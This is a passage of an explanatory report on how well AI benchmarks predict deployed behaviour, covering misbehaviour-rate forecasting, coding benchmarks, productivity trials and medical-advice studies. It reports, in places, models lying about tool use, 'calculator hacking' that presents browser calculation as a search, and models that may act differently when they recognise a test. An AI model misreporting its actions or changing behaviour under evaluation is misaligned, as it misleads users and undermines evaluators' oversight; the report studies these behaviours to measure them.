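For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the production results, although they had updated their software after the model's release. Over several releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If a problem occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would have been 15 or about 7.

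Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this partly reflects the wide range of rates. Some problems are thousands of times more common than others, so any forecast that separates the common ones from the rare ones will correlate strongly with the actual rates.

Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that replays would be more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, but the results did not support it (p = 0.66). Replays were more accurate for only 11 of the 20 problems. They were also more accurate than forecasts from Challenging Prompts, though narrowly (p = 0.047).

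Replays were more useful when rates changed a lot. For problems whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, their estimates were also closer to the actual rate than the previous rate was on 8 of 11 such problems. Developers need warning of these changes, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change, and the comparison is biased against the old rates because the problems were chosen for having changed.

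The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking," in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, a 21-fold error. To find the cause of such errors, they had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. Since the model and the type of conversation were the same, the rates should have matched production. The rates for several problems didn't, and differences between the replay software and the live product explained most of the largest errors. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

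OpenAI's finding partly addresses a weakness in the comparison of APIs and chat products, which is that Wang and colleagues couldn't confirm which model they had reached. OpenAI knew which model it was running and still found that the surrounding software changed the model's behaviour. The finding concerns rare misbehaviour, so it doesn't show how much accuracy would change.

Agents are harder to replay, because each step depends on files and services that may have changed since. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the tools in about 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost exactly the 50% expected by chance, once the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only services.

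Even a perfect replay would be estimating a rate that changes during deployment. The rate of a typical problem varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. Changes to system prompts during a deployment may be part of the reason.

### What the replays miss

A replay can reveal only problems that occur in the sample. If a failure has probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

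$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Replaying a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of catching a failure that happens once in ten million. OpenAI says the practical limit of its experiments is a failure rate of about one in 200,000 messages, and it continues to use tests designed to provoke rare failures.

The replays also regenerate only a single reply, so they leave out how users respond to a new model and what they start asking of it. The ChatGPT forecasts excluded API and business traffic and conversations with attached files, so they would not have covered the billing company's requests. The researchers also did not forecast whether answers were correct or useful, although OpenAI suggests that the same method could work for any property of a deployed model.

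Outsiders also can't see private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Errors were about 37 times as large for problems linked to agents and tools as for other problems, probably because old, short chats rarely involve either.

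Model rankings from WildChat agreed only moderately with those from production. For a given problem, the rank correlation between models' rates in the two settings averaged 0.57. WildChat rankings agreed much more closely with those from Petri, a tool that creates artificial conversations to test alignment. The models came from several developers, and WildChat and Petri put 53 of 55 pairs in the same order. One would expect less agreement between natural and artificial conversations if recognising a test changed some models' behaviour much more than others'. This is only weak evidence against such a difference, because Sheahan and Carroll used an OpenAI model as the judge and had to infer the identity of some models in the Petri results from their release dates.

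### What providers and evaluators could still test

A provider could find out why chat products score lower by testing one confirmed version of a model through the API, then adding the product's system prompt, filters, tools and other layers one at a time and repeating the same questions after each addition. Running the plain API condition twice would show how much scores vary by chance. If the gap disappeared when the API and the chat product used the same version, the likely explanation for Wang and colleagues' results would be that the two had been running different variants. Outside auditors could check much of this if providers attached a version number to every chat reply.

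To measure how a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test, researchers need to compare the same task with and without signs of a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates cues in the task from cues in its environment, using records of the UK AI Security Institute's own work with a coding agent. Evaluators can make the environment more realistic, but some high-stakes tasks may look like tests in any environment because people don't yet give them to models.

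The effect of evaluation awareness is easier to measure in ordinary coding work. Researchers could take several hundred past billing tickets and prepare three versions of each: the original; one with signs of a benchmark, such as a request for `solution.py`; and one with equally large edits unrelated to testing. They would run hidden tests on the code written for each version and compare success rates separately for each model. If the benchmark-like version changed success rates and the neutral edits didn't, the likely cause would be that models recognized the test, especially if the change were larger for models that more often classified that version as a test. If no model's success rate moved by more than a percentage point, the company could ignore evaluation awareness when choosing a model for this work, even if every candidate recognized the test.

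## Whether coding scores predict performance in real codebases

HumanEval and MBPP test isolated functions, but the billing company needs patches that its reviewers will merge into a large existing system. Researchers have built benchmarks between these two levels, ranging from whole classes to entire repositories. At each level, scores can fall because the task is harder, because the model lacks context, or because of how the benchmark grades answers.

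### Whole classes from real projects

*Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) tested how well seven models, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, write classes, which are units of code that combine data with the functions that work on it. The test used 100 classes that researchers had written for an earlier benchmark, ClassEval, and 400 classes from open-source projects. For each class, the models received a skeleton with the function signatures and docstrings, and had one attempt to write the rest.

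The models passed 84% to 89% of the tests on the ClassEval benchmark but only 25% to 34% on classes from real projects. Memorization probably had little effect, because scores were similar for classes from older projects, which the models may have trained on, and for classes from projects created after their training data ended. The ClassEval ranking was also little help in predicting performance on the real classes. ClassEval scores differed by only about 5 points, while the drop on the older real classes ranged from 51.8 points for Codestral to 62.2 for GPT-OSS.

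The errors were also of different kinds.

| Share of errors (%) | ClassEval | Older real classes | Newer real classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test's check failed | 71.8 | 5.3 | 17.6 |
| An object lacked an attribute or function | 2.1 | 49.4 | 45.7 |
| The code used the wrong type of data | 2.3 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| The code used an undefined name | 14.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Code for the ClassEval tasks usually ran but gave a wrong answer. Code for the real classes more often crashed over a missing attribute, which Rahman and colleagues see as a weakness in object-oriented programming. But Python classes normally define their attributes inside function bodies, which the skeletons left out. A program called Pynguin generated the tests, so some may have relied on attributes that the models could not have inferred. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish whether the tests capture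 what each class was meant to do.

The models also could not see the rest of the project. The gap persisted among classes with few links to other code, but Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that missing context may explain part of it. They cite a related benchmark, RepoClassBench, on which models started at a similar 24% to 34% and gained 40 to 54 percentage points when they could explore the repository with tools and revise their work. Their advice that organizations should expect pass rates of 25% to 34% is therefore too pessimistic for a coding agent that can read the whole project.

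### Completions modelled on developers' behaviour

*DevBench* (Golnari, Kumarappan and colleagues, 2026) draws on Microsoft's records of more than a billion code completions, the suggestions an editor offers while a developer types. The records include whether the developer accepted, rejected or edited each suggestion. The team used them to define six task categories, such as calling a library correctly or continuing a pattern in the surrounding code. To protect developers' privacy, the team had GPT-4o write 1,800 new items in six programming languages, and two people reviewed each one.

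DevBench takes only its task categories from real use, not the tasks themselves. Reviewers rejected tasks that were too easy or looked like textbook examples, so a DevBench score doesn't estimate how often a model's suggestions would work in a live editor.

Golnari and colleagues compared nine models on code completion. Claude 4 Sonnet came first, with code that passed the tests 84.8% of the time, and GPT-4o came fifth with 77.2%. But GPT-4o came first when another language model rated the same completions for relevance and helpfulness. They had tuned this judge on 10,000 real completions so that its scores would follow developers' decisions to accept or reject them. The model whose code passes the most tests may therefore not be the one whose code developers accept most often. Microsoft could check which ranking better predicts live use by comparing both with how often developers accept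 and keep each model's suggestions.

### SWE-bench and its retirement

SWE-bench, released in 2023, extended coding benchmarks to whole repositories. A model receives a bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code as it was before developers resolved the issue, and writes a patch. The patch must pass two sets of hidden tests, one checking that it resolves the issue and the other that it doesn't break existing behavior.

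Some of these tests rejected correct patches. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the problems. OpenAI kept 500 and released them in August 2024. The research group Epoch AI later described the setup as realistic and estimated that only 5% to 10% of the 500 problems were flawed.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests as one reason. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%,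 the tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for.

OpenAI chose problems that o3 had struggled with, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. It found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure further improvement.

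The other reason was contamination, meaning that models had trained on the problems or their solutions. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some original fixes. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description didn't, along with the approximate software version that introduced it.

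*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% on HumanEval and MBPP between the problems most and least similar to training data. Some of that gap may exist because common problems are easier.

Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so a company can't correct a published score by subtracting a fixed amount. Contamination can also change how models rank, as unequal preparation does.

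As a replacement, OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks the JetBrains researchers split into several requests. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But in July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An audit by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, had found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers had found 34.1% broken.

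If these figures are right, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score between 66% and 73%, so at least 7 to 14 points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, and models may have solved others from memory or by guessing what the tests required. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish the results of such audits, with a second score for any cleaner subset. OpenAI published its overall findings but not its labels for individual tasks.

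### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

Even tests without such faults cover only some of what matters to a project. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) calls passing them a necessary first step, but a patch also affects how easily developers can maintain the code. The research organization METR measured how much this matters by keeping the tasks and patches the same and changing only who graded the patches.

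In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would have an adjusted score of 50%.

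The maintainers' adjusted scores were on average 24.2 points lower than the test scores (standard error 2.7). METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Their objections included poor style, damage to other code, and failure to fix the original problem.

If maintainers never accept a patch that fails the tests, then

$$P(\text{accepted}) = P(\text{passes}) \times P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{passes})$$

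A ranking of models by test scores predicts their ranking by accepted patches only if maintainers accept a similar share of each model's passing patches. Suppose model A passes the tests on 80% of tasks and maintainers accept 45% of those patches, while model B passes on 72% and maintainers accept 60%. If maintainers reject every patch that fails the tests, they accept 36% of model A's patches and 43% of model B's, even though model A leads by 8 points on the benchmark. METR checked that assumption on 27 problems and found one exception.

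This could happen with real models, since METR found that GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than Anthropic's models. But the study had only 30 to 63 passing patches from each model, too few to rank models with similar acceptance rates.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review, and better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The maintainers ignored the usual requirement to include new tests, which favored the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

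In actual use, the gap between agents and people can be much smaller. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) reports that, among pull requests meant to make software faster, projects merged 57% of those from agents and 65% of those from people. However, developers may have discarded or improved the agents' worst patches before submitting them. Half of the agents' merged pull requests were accepted within about two minutes, which leaves little time for a careful review. Merging is therefore a better outcome measure in projects that require code review first.

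### Code-review tools on an expert set and in live use

*CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmark rankings of 11 AI code review tools with developers' behaviour. It scored the tools on a conventional benchmark of 50 pull requests, in which experts had listed 136 issues that a good reviewer should find. It also scored them on public GitHub pull requests, where a language model judged whether developers went on to fix what a tool had pointed out.

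Precision is the share of a tool's comments that match an issue that counts, and recall is the share of those issues that the tool finds. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R, and is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

What counts as an issue depends on who decides. In the live data, it is whatever the developer fixed, and in the expert set, it is whatever the experts listed. Suppose a cautious tool makes 5 comments and a talkative one makes 20. The developer fixes 6 issues, but an expert reading the same code lists 20. (All the numbers are invented.)

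| Tool and standard | Matching comments | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, developer's fixes | 4 of 5 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Talkative, developer's fixes | 6 of 20 | 30% | 100% | 46% |
| Cautious, expert's list | 4 of 5 | 80% | 20% | 32% |
| Talkative, expert's list | 10 of 20 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The cautious tool has the higher precision by both standards. It also has the higher F1 by the developer's standard, but the talkative tool has the higher F1 by the expert's, because the expert's longer list lowers the cautious tool's recall.

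The real results followed this pattern. Rankings on the expert set and in live use had a correlation of 0.69 when tools were ranked by precision and −0.05 when they were ranked by F1. Zhang and colleagues argue that precision transfers because both standards penalize low-value comments, which developers ignore and experts leave off their list. Recall depends on which issues a tool misses, and developers and experts disagree about which issues matter. Agreement between the rankings rose steadily as the researchers gave precision more weight in the combined score, which supports this explanation.

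With only 11 tools, both correlations are uncertain. The 95% interval for precision runs from 0.12 to 0.94, and a standard approximation gives roughly −0.63 to 0.57 for F1. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that precision rankings transfer to some extent, but it doesn't rule out moderate agreement on F1.

Changes in F1 transferred better than rankings by F1. Some tools' scores shifted suddenly in the live data, often around the date of a product update. In five cases, there were runs on the expert set from before and after the shift. F1 on the expert set moved in the same direction as in the live data in all five cases, and the size of the change agreed to within 3 points in four. A team could therefore use the expert set to check whether an update had improved its own tool, even if the F1 ranking of competing tools was unreliable.

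A developer's response is an imperfect measure of quality, because developers sometimes ignore good advice or fix only what is easy. More than half of the pull requests in the live data had no human activity after the tool's review, and the researchers excluded those. As a check, experts judged 150 comments without seeing how the developers responded. The tools whose comments they found most accurate tended to have the highest live precision, again with a correlation of 0.69.

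The surrounding software also affected how much the choice of model mattered. When the researchers ran three combinations of models in one simple harness, each found 48 of the experts' issues, although not the same 48. In a different harness, recall varied by 15.4 points between models. Most of the researchers work at Martian, which maintains the benchmark, and two work at companies whose tools it ranks, so an independent replication would be useful.

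### More realistic tasks or better grading

Newer benchmarks are meant to close the gap with more realistic tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) contains 100 change requests that practising engineers wrote for 87 open-source projects. Its median reference solution changes 471 lines, compared with an average of about 17 in METR's sample. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses ten tasks from companies' private codebases, so models can't have learned the solutions from the public internet. The tasks include work on billing and taxes.

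The table gives recent scores from Pigott for ExpertCrowd-SWE, and from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* for two other new coding benchmarks.

| Score (%) | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | – | 67.3 | 63.7 | 46.5 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1 | 45.5 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9 | 62.3 | 65.5 | 56.3 |

Fable 5.1 comes last on all three, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score close together and their order varies. That fits the earlier evidence that wide gaps transfer better than narrow ones. But on Real-SWE, Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which scores 9 to 17 points higher on the other benchmarks. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, and Fable 5.1 ran in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, whereas Pigott ran every model on one platform. Chance or the harness could explain the reversal. Either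 way, a company choosing a model can't assume that realistic benchmarks will rank the models in the same order.

METR's study is the main evidence that the grading is to blame. SWE-bench Verified already used problems from real projects, yet about half of the patches that passed its tests fell short when maintainers reviewed them. More realistic tasks can't remove that gap if the tests still don't measure what maintainers care about. They could widen it, since a patch of several hundred lines gives a reviewer more to object to than a 17-line patch.

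Automated grading can be broader than ordinary tests. ExpertCrowd-SWE, one of the newer benchmarks, improves on them by giving partial credit and including conditions meant to capture what a maintainer would refuse to merge. For nearly half of its tasks, the grader also had to classify extra patches correctly, such as lazy or deliberately deceptive ones. These checks show that the grader works as its designers intended, but not that independent maintainers would agree with it.

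Access to the repository probably explains much of the gap between Rahman and colleagues' low scores and what agents can do in real projects, so realistic conditions matter. But METR's result is good evidence that, even on real tasks, ordinary tests overstate how many first attempts are ready to merge.

Researchers could measure how much each factor contributes by collecting several hundred past tickets from private codebases and preparing a simplified, self-contained version of every ticket. About 20 combinations of model and harness would attempt both versions. Researchers would then evaluate the same patches with ordinary tests, an expert-designed grader and reviews by the projects' maintainers. The maintainers would also review human patches without knowing who wrote them. Each agent would get one chance to revise its work after feedback.

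If the tests and the maintainers ranked the agents similarly on the original tickets but not on the simplified ones, it would be more useful to work on realistic tasks. If the tests and the maintainers still disagreed on the original tickets after the agents had revised their patches, the problem would be the grading. The expert-designed grader would be a good substitute for human review if it agreed with a maintainer about as often as two maintainers agree with each other.

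## Whether higher scores lead to better outcomes for users

In METR's study, maintainers judged patches that models had written alone. In most products, a person also decides what to ask, reads the reply and chooses whether to act on it. A higher-scoring model helps only if these steps don't cancel out the improvement. A study of software developers found no clear benefit from a higher-scoring model, and in a trial of medical advice, people with a model did no better than people without one. Trials of professionals' productivity are more encouraging.

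### Nineteen days without Fable 5

It is hard to learn much by comparing people who use different models, because experienced developers may adopt new models first and save them for the hardest jobs. An export control directive happened to create a better comparison. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to the model. Access resumed on July 1.

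*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during those three days. During the suspension they mostly used Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. Claude Code can add a line naming the model to pull requests it helps write, so Hua could see which model each developer had used. The main outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days.

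Merge rates also change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as holidays. Hua therefore used a difference-in-differences design, with 8,908 developers who stayed on Opus 4.8 as controls. Suppose the Fable 5 users merged 94% of their pull requests when they had the model and 91% when they didn't, while the controls merged 93% and 92% on the same days. (These numbers are invented.) The estimated effect of access is then

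$$(94 - 91) - (93 - 92) = 2 \text{ points}$$

The method assumes that the two groups' merge rates would have moved in parallel if the government had not stepped in.

Hua compared the suspension with the average of the periods before and after it, when Fable 5 was available. The merge rate was 1.4 points higher with access, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could be anything from a small loss to a modest gain. Hua's method should give a result near zero when the suspension is compared with the two weeks before Fable 5's release, since nobody had the model in either period. The result was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which may be chance but gives some reason for caution because it is larger in size than the estimated effect of Fable 5.

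Hua also studied five ordinary upgrades, comparing the same developers' pull requests in the weeks before and after each release.

| Upgrade | Developers who switched | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro (points) | Change in merge rate (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 115 | 10.9 | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 113 | 4.9 | −0.1 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 404 | 10.0 | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
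| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 458 | 10.7 | −1.7 (−5.9 to +2.6) |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 118 | 18.1 | −3.5 (−7.8 to +0.9) |

The pooled change was −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). These developers chose to switch, so this comparison is more open to confounding than the one based on the suspension, and a fault in Claude Code affected the week after the Opus 4.7 release. But the interval is much narrower, and its upper end is an average improvement of only 0.2 points in the merge rate.

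### What the merges measured

The merge rate had little room to rise. Developers who upgraded had merged 95.0% of their pull requests in the week before, so their rate could have risen by at most 5 percentage points. The Fable 5 users merged 91.8% of the pull requests they opened during the suspension, so their rate could have risen by at most 8.2 points.

Few of these merges reflected a second person's opinion of the code. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from another account. The median time from opening a pull request to merging it was under half an hour. Such a merge shows that the developer considered the job finished. METR's maintainers, reviewing other people's patches, would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. If Fable 5 wrote cleaner code than Opus 4.8, these merges would rarely have shown it.

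The developers also used Fable 5 less than the design suggests. They had it for only three days before the suspension, and after it came back they named it in 26.9% of their pull requests. On average, its share of pull requests was 54 percentage points higher when it was available than during the suspension. Dividing the 1.4-point estimate by 0.54 gives an effect of 2.7 points for each pull request that used Fable 5, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. The top of that interval is about the largest improvement that was possible.

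Only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description, so the sample might be unusual. However, developers merged pull requests that named the model about as often as those that didn't.

Hua looked for effects on outcomes that had more room to change. The most informative is the share of pull requests that failed an automated check, because it doesn't depend on the developer's opinion. About 19% of the pull requests that ran checks had a failure, and the upgrades changed that share by +0.3 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +2.0). Developers who upgraded also merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't, but the interval for that difference is −4.9% to +10.2%.

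The study is good evidence that a 10-point lead on SWE-Bench Pro did not quickly produce a large rise in the share of an agent's work that developers accepted. But Hua didn't measure how long the work took, and had only rough indicators of its difficulty, such as the length of its description. So the title's claim that these models "did not get more work done" is stronger than the data support.

Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents tasks the older model could already do. Results on harder work fit this explanation. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation. Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1% and Opus 4.8 on 8.3%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Newer models also fall short on some jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own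 work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. A developer who already merges 95% of an agent's pull requests may not benefit from a stronger model until they give it jobs that used to be too hard.

A company that only counted merges in its logs could have ranked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in the wrong order. On seven days in July and August, the merge rate for pull requests naming Opus 4.8 was 2.6 percentage points higher than for those naming Fable 5. When Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same repository, the difference shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. Much of the original gap came from differences in which developers used each model and in which repositories.

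### Trials of professionals' productivity

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, found that better models save people time. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers worked on tasks such as revising a financial report or evaluating a vendor's contract. Each participant used either no AI or one of 13 models of different ages and sizes. Tasks took about 8% less time with a model released one year later, or roughly two minutes less on a 25-minute task. Experts graded the work out of 7, and a grade of at least 5 doubled the participant's pay.

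Merali also had the models do the analytical and writing tasks alone. The models' grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best averaged more than 6. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whether their model was weak or strong. People using the weaker models improved on what the model would have produced alone, but those using the strongest handed in worse work than the model's own, even though better work would have earned them more.

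Merali concludes that users lowered the quality of the strongest models' work towards that of their own. This may be right, but the averages don't show how it happened. Participants may have made good answers worse by rewriting them, or never received good answers because they asked about only part of the task. In either case, stronger models saved participants time without improving the quality of their work.

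Results were better in an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators, also published as *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. Merali (2024) found that a tenfold increase in computing power made the translators 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators. Translation may have gone better than consulting because the text to be translated already contains most of the information the model needs, so translators have less to explain.

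Hua contrasts the null result with the 8% a year that Merali found, but the two are compatible. New Opus models came out about two months apart in 2026. At 8% a year, two months of progress would save

$$1 - 0.92^{2/12} \approx 1.4\%$$

of the time a task takes. An effect of that size would be invisible in Hua's estimate of weekly merged pull requests, which has an interval about 15 points wide. Merali's participants used a chat window with few tools, so the rate for current coding agents could be quite different.

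*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial of software developers, in which 16 developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI. Those tasks took 19% longer (95% interval 2% to 39%).

In a second experiment, begun in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time developers spent on tasks by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because some developers who liked working with AI refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without it, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. The change since early 2025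 suggests that newer tools help more. But the developers had also gained experience with AI, and neither trial compared a stronger model with a weaker one.

In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly gave participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the most direct evidence here that a stronger model can make people much more productive. But it comes from one task with a precise goal, and from two models released four months apart during a period of rapid progress.

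People can also speed up part of a job without finishing more work. For Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 400 social scientists to receive two months of Claude Code. Over the next six months, they began 14% more empirical projects than the control group but submitted or posted no more papers. Papers often take longer than six months, so the extra projects may still lead to some. Even so, the result is a good reason to measure the outcome people ultimately care about as well as the first one that changes.

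### Medical advice for the public

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such chatbots help. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, to treat as their own. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose a response on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right level of care and listed the relevant conditions for each scenario.

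The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that used their normal methods, usually a search engine or a trusted website. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition was mentioned.

| Relevant condition named (%) | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
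|---|---|---|---|
| By the model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| By the model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| By the participant, in the final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |

The control group was significantly more likely to name a relevant condition than all three groups with a model, with 1.76 times their odds. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time on average, but participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group.

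The table shows that information was lost at two points. First, many participants left out information that the model needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information, and in 9 of those the user never mentioned any more symptoms. The second loss was larger. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but participants included one in about half as many of their final answers. The models typically suggested two or three conditions, only a third of which were correct, and participants were not much better than chance at picking the right ones.

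The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Some of the gap may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models listed more when working alone, the scoring favoured them. The scoring can't explain the result of the comparison with the control group, because both groups of people answered the same question.

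A conventional benchmark would not have revealed the problem. Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did using them. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

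Simulated patients were not much better predictors. The researchers had GPT-4o play the participant in 300 conversations, and it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. If simulations perfectly predicted the differences between scenarios, a scenario that was 10 points easier for simulated patients would also be 10 points easier for people, which is a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care and close to zero for naming conditions. These comparisons are between scenarios, and three models are too few to show whether MedQA or simulated patients would rank models correctly.

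The data are also old. Participants used the models between August and October 2024, and current models may be better at asking for missing details and making the most urgent advice stand out, so the 2024 figures shouldn't be used as estimates for current chatbots. The problem probably hasn't disappeared, since newer models still lost 14 to 22 points in Li and colleagues' tests when users revealed information gradually. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) has since tested a newer kind of system in a primary care clinic. That is closer to real care than a written scenario, but a feasibility study can't replace a trial that randomly assigns patients a stronger or weaker model.

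### What users ask, notice and accept

A benchmark score describes what a model does with a question that someone else has prepared. The outcome for a user also depends on what the user asks, notices and accepts. In a simplified form,

$$P(\text{good outcome}) = a \times q \times u$$

where a is the probability that the user gives the model enough information, q is the probability that the model then gives a good answer, and u is the probability that the user recognizes and acts on it. Most benchmarks measure only q. Suppose a is 70% and u is 50%, roughly as in the medical trial. If a new model raises q from 90% to 99%, good outcomes rise only from 31.5% to 34.7%, so a 9-point gain on the benchmark becomes a 3-point gain for users.

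*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the missing first step the "preformulation gap". Benchmark cases are already organized, whereas patients have to work out which of their symptoms matter. Doctors do much of this work by taking a history. In a 1975 study, doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. As with the eye-screening system in Thai clinics, the test left out the part of the job where many of the problems occurred.

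A better model could help users by asking good questions or explaining its advice clearly. A test that gives the model complete cases wouldn't measure either skill, so the benefit to users might be larger than the model's benchmark lead suggests.

This may also explain why the productivity results differ so much. In METR's pilot, everyone had the same well-defined task and could time the script to see whether a suggestion had worked, so a and u were probably high. Merali's consultants had no such check on a written report. Hua's developers accepted nearly everything, perhaps because they asked only for work that either model could do. None of these studies was designed to test this explanation, and one could easily fit a similar explanation to almost any set of results.

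At the billing company, software writes most of the requests, so *a* depends largely on whether the harness fetches the right schema, and *u* depends largely on whether reviewers can tell a good patch from a bad one. If the harness and the reviewers both do this well, a better model should help the company more than it helped the people in the medical trial.

### Randomizing the model

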